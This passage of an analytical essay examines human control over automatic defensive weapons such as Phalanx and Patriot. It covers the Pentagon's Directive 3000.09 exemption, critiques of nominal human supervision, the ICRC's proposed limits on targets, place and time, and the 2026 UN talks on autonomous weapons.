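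The supervision condition is hard to reconcile with the reason for the exemption, because an attack that comes too fast for a person to approve the shot may also come too fast for a person to cancel it. The definition partly avoids this problem by requiring the operator to prevent only unacceptable damage, not every wrong shot. An operator who stops a gun after its first mistake could meet the condition if that mistake was tolerable. A burst fired at a flock of birds might be tolerable, but one fired at an airliner would not. Active protection systems on tanks fire too quickly for anyone to supervise a shot, so it is unclear how they could meet the condition.

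A programme that qualifies for the exemption saves time and avoids the risk that a senior official will refuse it. It must still pass realistic tests, a legal review and the Pentagon's ordinary approval process for new weapons, and the armed forces must certify that its operators are properly trained. Officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify the weapon in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

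Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through senior review or would go through it.

Officials have also described the policy inaccurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) reports a defence official's claim that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to fire without further action by an operator, and it makes some of these weapons easier to approve. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from the same month about a revised manual on choosing targets, reports a similar claim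 by a Pentagon official. But the manual suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The exemption is a more candid statement of policy than either official's, since it allows a machine to fire first in certain conditions.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained a narrower exemption for defensive weapons. The two versions compare as follows.

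| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Installations with people in them | Static defence | Static defence, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board | Defence by weapons on board | Defence by weapons on board, by networked weapons, or both |
| Unmanned vehicles and vessels | Not in the exemption | In the exemption when operationally deployed |
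| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for places and craft with people; no such condition for unmanned craft |
| People as targets | Excluded by name | Excluded by the limit to "materiel targets" |

The addition of unmanned craft matters most, because two of the reasons for the exemption need not apply to them. A gun defending an unmanned boat has no crew on board to save, although losing the boat might expose crewed ships nearby. The paragraph on unmanned craft also does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. As worded, it covers a slow attack by a single drone, which a remote operator might have ample time to assess. An operator must still supervise the weapon, which on an unmanned craft normally requires a working radio link.

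In 2012 the department also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not repeat this rule. The change may make little difference in practice, because the newer definition of such weapons still requires an operator to select the targets. But the earlier version explicitly covered loss of contact, which enemy jamming makes likely.

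The two versions have much the same rules on targeting people. Both exclude a sentry gun that selects people as targets from the exemption but don't ban it, so its developers would have to seek the senior approvals. Neither version limits the defensive exemption to targets with nobody inside. A crewed speedboat or aircraft is equipment in the ordinary sense of the word, so a weapon that attacks one automatically could apparently qualify.

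The 2023 rewrite also added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review, and a working group to advise on that review. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. For defensive weapons, the rewrite mostly widened what programmes could do without senior approval.

### The update ordered in 2026

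President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates the signing to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September.

The Pentagon had not published an update by late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a story in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that draws on the Washington Post. No published update is known since then, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. So it is unknown whether the exemption for defensive weapons will stay the same, widen or disappear.

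The memorandum contains nothing specific on defensive weapons, and its main aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It does call for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition even if that person didn't approve any shots.

Congress may set its own conditions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and create a central register of failures and near misses. It would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, end an engagement and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected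 their targets. The committee proposed these requirements even though it broadly supports autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

### Commanders and the drone problem

Drones leave defenders short of time mainly because so many can attack at once. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, predicted that enemy swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. He said the Army would push the boundaries, "because we have to", to get a system that can tell threats from other objects, identify them positively and choose the right interceptor or jammer by itself.

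Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* took this to mean destroying drones without involving a human. Gainey didn't quite say that in the quoted remarks, since a system could select an interceptor automatically and still wait for someone to approve the launch. He also described automatic selection as a goal, and he emphasised adding sensors, intelligence and people more than autonomy alone. His remarks are good evidence of what a senior commander wants from drone defence, but they don't show that existing defences can identify drones reliably enough to achieve it.

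Defense One reports that the Marine Corps is already training with a vehicle-mounted system that can jam a drone or fire a missile or a 30 mm gun at it. In March 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make that system more autonomous.

By late 2026 the Pentagon's leadership was treating delay as a danger. In a memo of 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or refusal of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo is about how long it takes to approve, buy and field these weapons, and it contains no instruction to use automatic mode. But supporters of automatic fire make the same argument about the delay while an operator decides whether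 to press the button.

### When the forecast is wrong

Even if all of this is right, the crew still has to choose its settings in advance, based on what it expects to come within range. The weapon applies those settings even if something else turns up. A crew might lower the minimum speed to catch drones after checking that no friendly aircraft are due, and then a damaged helicopter returns early with a dead transponder. Anyone who knew about the helicopter would hold fire, but the crew didn't know about it when they chose settings that were sound for the situation they expected.

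This difficulty is more serious than ordinary machine error because it can arise when every part of the weapon works perfectly. The Department of Defense includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure that designers must allow for. Testing can help with situations that someone has thought of, but an enemy has good reason to look for others.

Supporters reply that a crew can make the forecast easier by limiting the time and area it covers. Suppose that something nobody would want to shoot passes and meets a gun's stored rules once every 1,000 hours on average. A crew that leaves the gun in automatic mode for a 90-day deployment, or 2,160 hours, should expect about two such passes, with about an 88% chance of at least one. If the crew uses automatic mode only during attack warnings that add up to two hours, the chance falls to about one in 500. A smaller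 zone also helps. When objects cross an area on random straight paths, halving the zone's radius halves the number that enter it.

The real reduction is probably smaller, since friendly aircraft are more likely to be in the air during an attack than at other times. Short activation also requires the crew to predict when an attack is coming. The Stark's crew would have had to expect the missiles to have had its gun in automatic mode. A smaller zone leaves less time for a second shot if the first one misses. The reply is therefore strongest where there is good warning and little other traffic, such as for a warship in open water during a known missile threat. It is weaker for a base beside a busy airport that might face drones on any day of the year.

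Supervision is meant to cover what the forecast leaves out. Even a supervisor who is too slow to stop a shot may notice that an airliner has left its route, or that the friendly aircraft are back early, and take the weapon out of automatic mode before it has anything to shoot at. This is more realistic than expecting the supervisor to catch a mistake in the last two seconds, and operators should train for this sort of decision, according to The Cove's essay. The supervisor has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind the settings still hold.

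The directive requires a similar check throughout a weapon's life, with monitoring to detect changes in its surroundings that call for new tests. The Pentagon may not always do this. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. The survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, so it can't establish how well the Pentagon monitors its automatic defences.

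## The case that human supervision has become nominal

Supporters of automatic fire rely on a supervisor to notice what the crew's settings did not anticipate. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts, both scholars of international politics, argue that people who supervise air defence systems often can't do this, and that many operators who must approve each shot are little better able to. The title means both that control is meaningless when operators have no chance to deliberate and that it has come to mean less over the decades as machines took over more of the work.

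### A catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 countries have operated. The catalogue contains 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defence systems and six systems for stopping ballistic missiles. Each entry lists the system's manufacturer, users, history, maximum range, types of target, upgrades, automated functions, response time, and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. The last two roughly indicate how much a person can still do. Response time is the time from detection to firing in automatic mode. It is reported as about six seconds for five of the close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, and nine or ten seconds for the S-400.

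The catalogue has several limits, most of which it acknowledges. It draws on public material, including advertising, and manufacturers tend to emphasize autonomy to customers and downplay it at the United Nations. Rules of engagement are mostly secret, so the entries are better evidence of what a system can do than of how crews use it. No response time was available for Patriot, the system the study examines most closely. The catalogue also includes some systems because they had shot down airliners, so it can't show how common any problem is.

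Response time is also a weaker measure of human control than it seems, because it reflects how fast the machine works, whereas the time a person has depends mainly on how soon the threat will arrive. If a missile is 60 seconds away, a system that needs six seconds to prepare a shot leaves its operator more time than one that needs 20. Nobody can keep up with a six-second response in automatic mode, but a crew in semi-automatic mode may have more than six seconds to decide.

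### How the human role shrank

The main claim is that automation gradually reduced the operator's role. In the Second World War, a US Navy gunner with a Mark 14 sight still kept the enemy aircraft in his crosshairs by hand, while the sight worked out how far ahead to aim. As aircraft and missiles got faster, there was less time to respond, and engineers gave more of the work to computers. By the late 1970s, close-in weapons could track and fire automatically. Later upgrades, such as the late-1980s software changes that let Patriot intercept short-range ballistic missiles, required more automation. Each step was small, so there was no obvious moment at which to ask whether the operator's role still amounted to control.

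Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining role as "minimal" but "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do for most of a shift, then has seconds to judge whether the machine has classified an object correctly, using a display that the same machine produced. To judge this well, the operator needs to know how the software classifies tracks and where it tends to go wrong. Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage air battles, and the Army knew before 2003 that the system's classification was not fully reliable. According to the study, the Army kept promising a technical fix instead of warning the crews.

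The study also argues that a requirement to approve each shot becomes a time-limited veto when only seconds remain. It therefore classes some systems that need approval as "on the loop", where most writers would say "in the loop". This goes a little too far, because the two modes still differ when the operator has no time to think. If the crew freezes, the weapon fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

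Bode and Watts also argue that decades of operating these weapons created a norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate that need not be written down, and that people outside the armed forces came to accept a small human role as adequate. Meanwhile, diplomats concentrated on future weapons and left existing ones unexamined. Their best evidence for the norm is a 2020 document from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Even this coalition thought Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts respond that a person often can't use the override meaningfully.

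The study makes a good case that a reduced human role became normal, but a weaker case that the practice produced this standard without anyone choosing it. Governments may accept a small human role in missile defence because they have considered the matter and regard missiles as a special case. The standard was also at least partly stated, since the Pentagon's 2012 directive openly exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

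### Hawley's account of Patriot

Hawley (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems when he wrote it. He traces much of the trouble to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where the software is more likely to misidentify objects. Its automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

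When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews against using automatic mode. It began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because semi-automatic mode was too slow for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then shortened training and put less experienced people in the crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. No version of the paper came out until 2005, so outsiders have to rely on his account of what the 1992 draft contained.

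His central point is that automation turns the operator from a controller into a monitor, and that people are bad at monitoring. They have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Monitors also get less practice, so their skills fade. They are slower to notice when something unusual happens, and they have to work out what is going on before they can intervene. A long run without failures persuades them that checking is unnecessary, so they may be poorly prepared when the machine does fail.

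More automation should therefore mean more training, but the Army assumed it meant less. Before 2003 the Army taught crews fixed drills and treated success in them as readiness for duty. By 2017 it had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, soldiers still left the job before they became expert, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Officials were meanwhile content to say that a weapon was under "positive human control" if there was a "warm body" at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

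He recommends that crews treat the system as fallible and learn from experience when they can trust it. They should train on hard, ambiguous cases, because drills leave them no better than the software at handling surprises. Developers should test prototypes with expert operators early, since it is usually too late to change the design by the time of the formal tests. He also wants Patriot units to become more like air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, where people constantly look for small errors so they can fix them before they grow.

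These recommendations are hard to reconcile with Hawley's diagnosis. He says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate. If he is right, better training will prevent some mistakes but won't make supervision dependable. He seems to accept this, since he expects accidents like those of 2003 to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

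### What a real decision requires

An operator's approval adds something to the machine's judgement only if the operator is more likely to refuse a wrong proposal than a right one. To tell the two apart, the operator needs enough information beyond the machine's own conclusion. The operator also needs to understand how the system classifies objects and when it fails, to know which proposals to doubt, and needs time to check them. The operator must also have the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.

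Bode and Watts set out much the same conditions. They require operators to understand the system, its known weaknesses and the situation, and to be able to scrutinise the system's recommendations. They add that operators must be able to abort an attack and should have sources of intelligence other than the system's own output. They treat lack of time as an obstacle to meeting these conditions, not as a separate condition. Hawley's account shows why a button alone doesn't give operators the authority to refuse. In 2003 the crews trusted the system, as their training and their commanders had encouraged them to do.

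Suppose a missile battery is in semi-automatic mode. Its radar detects an approaching object, and the software classifies it as a missile that homes in on radars. The display recommends firing, and the operator has 20 seconds to decide. The object has not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The operator checks its speed, height and heading, but the software has already used those measurements to classify it. Headquarters may know of a friendly aircraft returning with a dead transponder, but asking would take 30 seconds. Nobody has told the operator that a fast, descending aircraft can fit the software's profile for this kind of missile. If the classification is correct, holding fire could kill the whole crew, so the operator fires.

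If the object is actually a friendly aircraft, the display looks the same and the operator still fires. The weapon cannot fire without the operator, but the outcome depends entirely on the software's classification.

Fixing one condition may not be enough. With 60 seconds, the operator could call headquarters, but would have little reason to without knowing about the software flaw. The crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute and still fired. A camera might help more. Bode and Watts quote publicity from Thales, the maker of the Crotale close-in missile system, saying that an infrared camera shows whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, while radar shows only that something is there. This is a manufacturer's claim, but a camera is the right kind of source because its picture can show the operator that the radar has misclassified an object.

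### Attacks stopped and mistakes made by hand

Defenders of these weapons can point to the Phalanx that saved the Gravely in 2024 and the Patriots that intercepted several Iraqi missiles in 2003. Patriot's record in 1991 is much less clear. Official statistics credited it with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the figure below 9%. Part of the difference arises because the official statistics counted an interception whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud to be lethal, whether or not it destroyed the Scud.

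People also make fatal mistakes when they have plenty of time and the machine decides nothing. The crew of the Stark observed the Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. Bode and Watts list this among cases similar to their own, but a pilot firing at an aircraft he has intercepted is poor evidence about automated air defence. Their evidence is also bound to consist largely of disasters, which can't show whether automated systems make more mistakes than manual ones. Bode explains in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that friendly-fire cases led more people to speak up and more reports to appear.

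The critics don't dispute that automation can be necessary. Hawley thinks that a defence against many ballistic missiles at once needs it, and he warns that operators who interfere too much can make matters worse. He criticizes the Army for using a mode suited to one kind of war in another without considering the differences. He also thinks that success can be dangerous, because belief in Patriot's performance in 1991 led the Army to relax. Stopping many missiles does not show that a person was in control. Bode and Watts are more concerned with who takes the blame. After a disaster, officials tend to cite human error, even if the operator could not realistically have done better.

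This argument is a good answer to governments that describe such weapons as being under human control, but it is less helpful to a commander who must choose how to run a battery. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for that permission, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule did no visible harm.

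### Work since 2025

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack, and to AI programs that help military staff choose targets. The anti-personnel loitering munitions that she and Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, during which the situation below may change. Their operators have far more time than the crew of a close-in gun but can still lack the information to judge a target. She concludes that decades of practice have led states to accept a reduced human role without intending to.

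Her first recommendation is to specify what the person is there to do. The purpose might be to correct the machine's errors, act as a fail-safe in an emergency, slow decisions down or keep someone accountable. A sailor watching a Phalanx in automatic mode can act as a fail-safe but probably can't correct errors, whereas an operator with a camera and a minute to decide may be able to do both.

Researchers still disagree about when human judgement matters most. Bode and Watts (2021) argued that control at the moment of use is decisive and that international law should make their conditions a hard limit. Read strictly, that would rule out automatic mode on most close-in guns. The 2026 monograph from US Army War College Press looks instead for human judgement across the whole engagement process. Bode has moved some way in that direction since 2021. Her 2025 paper calls for assigning roles to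 people throughout a system's life, and *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) also covers the whole life cycle. But she still thinks that working with a machine limits people's ability to understand a situation and act on their own judgement. In *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), her notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, she calls this ability human agency and describes it as an under-recognised part of control.

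Diplomats have not settled whether human judgement has to come before the weapon is switched on or at the moment it fires. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes an April 2026 report by the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both sides could accept that wording because it allows either reading.

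## The case for legal limits on targets, place and time

If a supervisor can't reliably judge each shot, governments could instead restrict what an automatic weapon may shoot at, where, and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has worked out detailed limits of this kind, most of them based on duties that armed forces already have.

### Three duties in the law of war

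International humanitarian law places three duties on anyone who carries out an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty to take precautions means doing whatever is feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target proves to be protected.

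These duties also apply to defensive fire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Turkey, the United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the three duties as customary law, which binds every state.

Using a ship's gun to shoot down a missile over open water easily meets all three duties. The missile is a weapon, destroying it saves the ship, and there are usually no civilians nearby. The legal difficulty is that things other than missiles could also set off the gun.

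### Firing without choosing the target

Someone who switches on an automatic weapon chooses only a description of what to hit, such as a range of speeds and headings, whereas a soldier with a rifle chooses a particular target at a particular moment. The weapon then fires at whatever fits the description. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats this as the root of the problem, because the user does not choose, and probably won't know, exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where.

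All three duties depend on those details. To judge proportionality, for example, a commander has to know who is near the target. A burst fired at a missile over empty water harms nobody, but a few minutes later the same burst might come down on a ferry.

The ICRC concludes that before commanders switch on a weapon, they must assess every strike it could make. The assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and any changes the commander could reasonably foresee. If a commander sets a weapon to attack troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it, the ICRC would call that an indiscriminate attack. A commander can make such an assessment only if the weapon has few possible targets and is active for a short time, which is the main reason for the ICRC's limits.

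This reasoning depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree, but it treats each attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can be sure of making the assessment. It cites the revised treaty rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper, argues that people cannot finish verifying a target by the time they switch the weapon on, because the duty to verify concerns the actual target. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally, and identifying the individual person or object. For a ship's gun, people can decide beforehand that anything fast and closing on the ship is a lawful target, but only the radar can establish that a particular object fits that description.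 If Sari is right, good settings are not enough for full verification, and either the machine or a person has to do the rest while the weapon is running.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit and limit

The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions. The first would cover weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon would be like firing blind. It is particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, and about swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways.

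The second covers autonomous weapons that target people. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their status, behaviour and intent, and can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much the same to a sensor. States also don't agree on a signal for surrender, since some treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This is a claim about risk, so it leaves open rare exceptions.

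For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used. It also calls for effective human supervision, so that a person can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The limit on targets would allow only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which remain military objects while the weapon is active. Other things become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, for example, but it becomes a civilian object again once they get off. A weapon that someone activated an hour earlier has no way to take account of that change.

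The ICRC points out that armed forces already observe most of these limits. They generally use autonomous weapons against military hardware, away from civilians and under supervision. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, cited the defence of warships against incoming missiles as an example. The ICRC argues that states should write the limits into law before practice changes.

### A ship's gun and a sentry gun under these limits

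The table applies the ICRC's proposals to a close-in gun such as Phalanx and to a sentry gun that fires at people without an operator's approval.

| | Ship's gun, automatic mode, against missiles | Sentry gun, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Probably, since it follows fixed rules on speed and course | Doubtful, since people's behaviour varies so much |
| Targets people | No | Yes, so the ICRC would prohibit it |
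| Type of target | Missiles, which are military by nature | People |
| Duration | Short, if the crew uses this mode only under threat | Potentially day and night |
| Area and scale | A few miles around the ship, with about 20 seconds of ammunition | A fixed strip of ground |
| Situation | Acceptable in open sea, doubtful in a busy strait | Acceptable only if barriers keep civilians out |
| Supervision | An operator can switch it off, but rarely before the first shot | An operator can switch it off, but may not stop the first shot |

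The ship's gun could meet the ICRC's limits in some uses. The current Phalanx can also fire at small boats, but a speedboat or fishing boat is a military objective only if someone is using it as one. The limit on targets would therefore allow automatic fire at missiles but not at such boats. A crewed fighter jet would be an acceptable target because it is military by nature, and the proposed ban covers only weapons triggered by people themselves, not by the aircraft they are in. An airliner would not be an acceptable target, but a radar might mistake it for one, so the crew would have to keep the gun out of automatic mode where airliners fly low enough to come within range.

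Supervision is the hardest limit for the ship's gun to meet. The ICRC says a person can cancel a close-in gun's attack when necessary, but this is optimistic for a weapon that may have only seconds to fire. In automatic mode, the gun meets this limit, like the Pentagon's supervision condition, only if "timely intervention" can mean shutting it down when conditions change or after a first mistake.

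The sentry gun fails the limit on targets because it shoots at people, however well it meets the limits on place and time. A camera can establish that someone is walking towards the fence, but not why. A supporter could argue that almost anyone who appears in a fenced and mined border strip is a soldier, and that a recorded warning gives them time to turn back. But the person might be a defector, a lost farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and might not understand the warning. The ICRC's case is therefore much stronger against the sentry gun than against a weapon that fires only at missiles.

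A sentry gun that only alerts an operator, as the SGR-A1 reportedly does, falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Super aEgis II is harder to classify because it has an automatic mode that its customers reportedly don't use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people. Under that wording, the automatic mode might make the gun illegal even if customers never use it.

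The limit on situations causes more problems for weapons that the ICRC shows no sign of wanting to ban. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) gave confining these weapons to places without civilians as only one example of a possible limit, but the 2026 paper makes it the limit itself. Read literally, it would rule out automatic rocket defence over a city, where the civilians present are the people the system protects. It would also rule out active protection for a tank in an inhabited street, where the case for the limit is stronger because the interceptor's blast could kill bystanders. A treaty could distinguish between the two by weighing the harm an interception is likely to cause against the harm it prevents, but the limit was meant to avoid that sort of judgement.

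### Why some governments oppose binding rules

The governments that oppose new limits do not claim that these weapons are outside the law. Their objections appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026. Russia said that international humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

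The United States was less categorical at the meeting and wanted governments to spend more time working out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore said that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

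Israel's reasons are harder to establish. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named Israel, Russia, the United States and India as mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations that year. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its account is better evidence of which states objected than of why they did.

The ICRC's legal argument gives these governments some support, because a treaty might seem redundant if existing law already forbids most of what the ICRC wants to forbid. The ICRC answers that developers and commanders need the rules spelled out, and it acknowledges that some of its proposals go beyond existing law. Austria added at the September meeting that without common rules each country will adopt its own interpretation. The American request for more time to clarify the law suggests that it is unclear how the law applies, though governments could clarify this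 without a binding treaty.

Singapore's objection is the most practical. A treaty without the United States, Russia or Israel would not bind some of the main makers and users of automatic defences. It might still influence them, and it would bind its members. But those members might then have to operate American or Israeli equipment under stricter rules than the American or Israeli armed forces follow.

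### The elements agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, they failed to agree to start treaty negotiations and agreed only to ten more days of talks the following year.

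In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned in a Reuters interview that technology might overtake the talks (bdnews24, 2026). The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called it a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical division.

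The report includes a definition, which the group had long been unable to settle. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said before the definition's adoption that it depends on what a system can do. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function.

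On that reading, the definition covers a close-in gun even though it is defensive, and even in semi-automatic mode, because it can still fire by itself. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, exempts defensive weapons from senior review. Meeting the definition doesn't make a weapon illegal, but the weapon would be subject to whatever controls states eventually adopt.

The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that people have picked out, such as one formation. A weapon that selects its own targets within a general category still falls under the definition. Phalanx does this in automatic mode, firing at anything that meets its rules. The exception might apply if a crew marked one incoming group of missiles and set the system to engage only those.

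Turkey then said that, in its understanding, one of the text's paragraphs on human control does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that control should not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey's interpretation would allow a crew to set a gun to automatic in advance, but it does not bind other governments.

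The agreed text appears to allow the same view. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target. Early in 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states pressed for binding language on human judgement and control. At the September meeting, Italy said that people exercise control under the agreed elements "directly or indirectly". Someone who chooses a gun's settings before an attack could be said to exercise control indirectly.

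The group gave up several protections to reach agreement. The ICRC complained in its August paper that the draft had lost an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature and contained no ban on targeting people. Neither the restriction nor such a ban appears in the chair's summary of the final version. Brazil said that last-minute changes had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability. It also said the group had weakened the prohibitions and failed to recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed a few delegations for late changes but considered the text a solid basis for negotiation.

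### A two-year mandate

Support for negotiations grew during the year. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, 66 of them parties to the CCW. According to an ICRC statement quoted by A News, 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee). An "instrument" need not be legally binding, so the vote doesn't show that 163 states want a binding treaty.

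The CCW's next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, but an Associated Press report carried by WFTV says their effort did not succeed.

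The dispute was partly over the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept it, and cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as saying that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028.

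The group is due to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, according to an explainer in A News. It could become a binding protocol, but that is not guaranteed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

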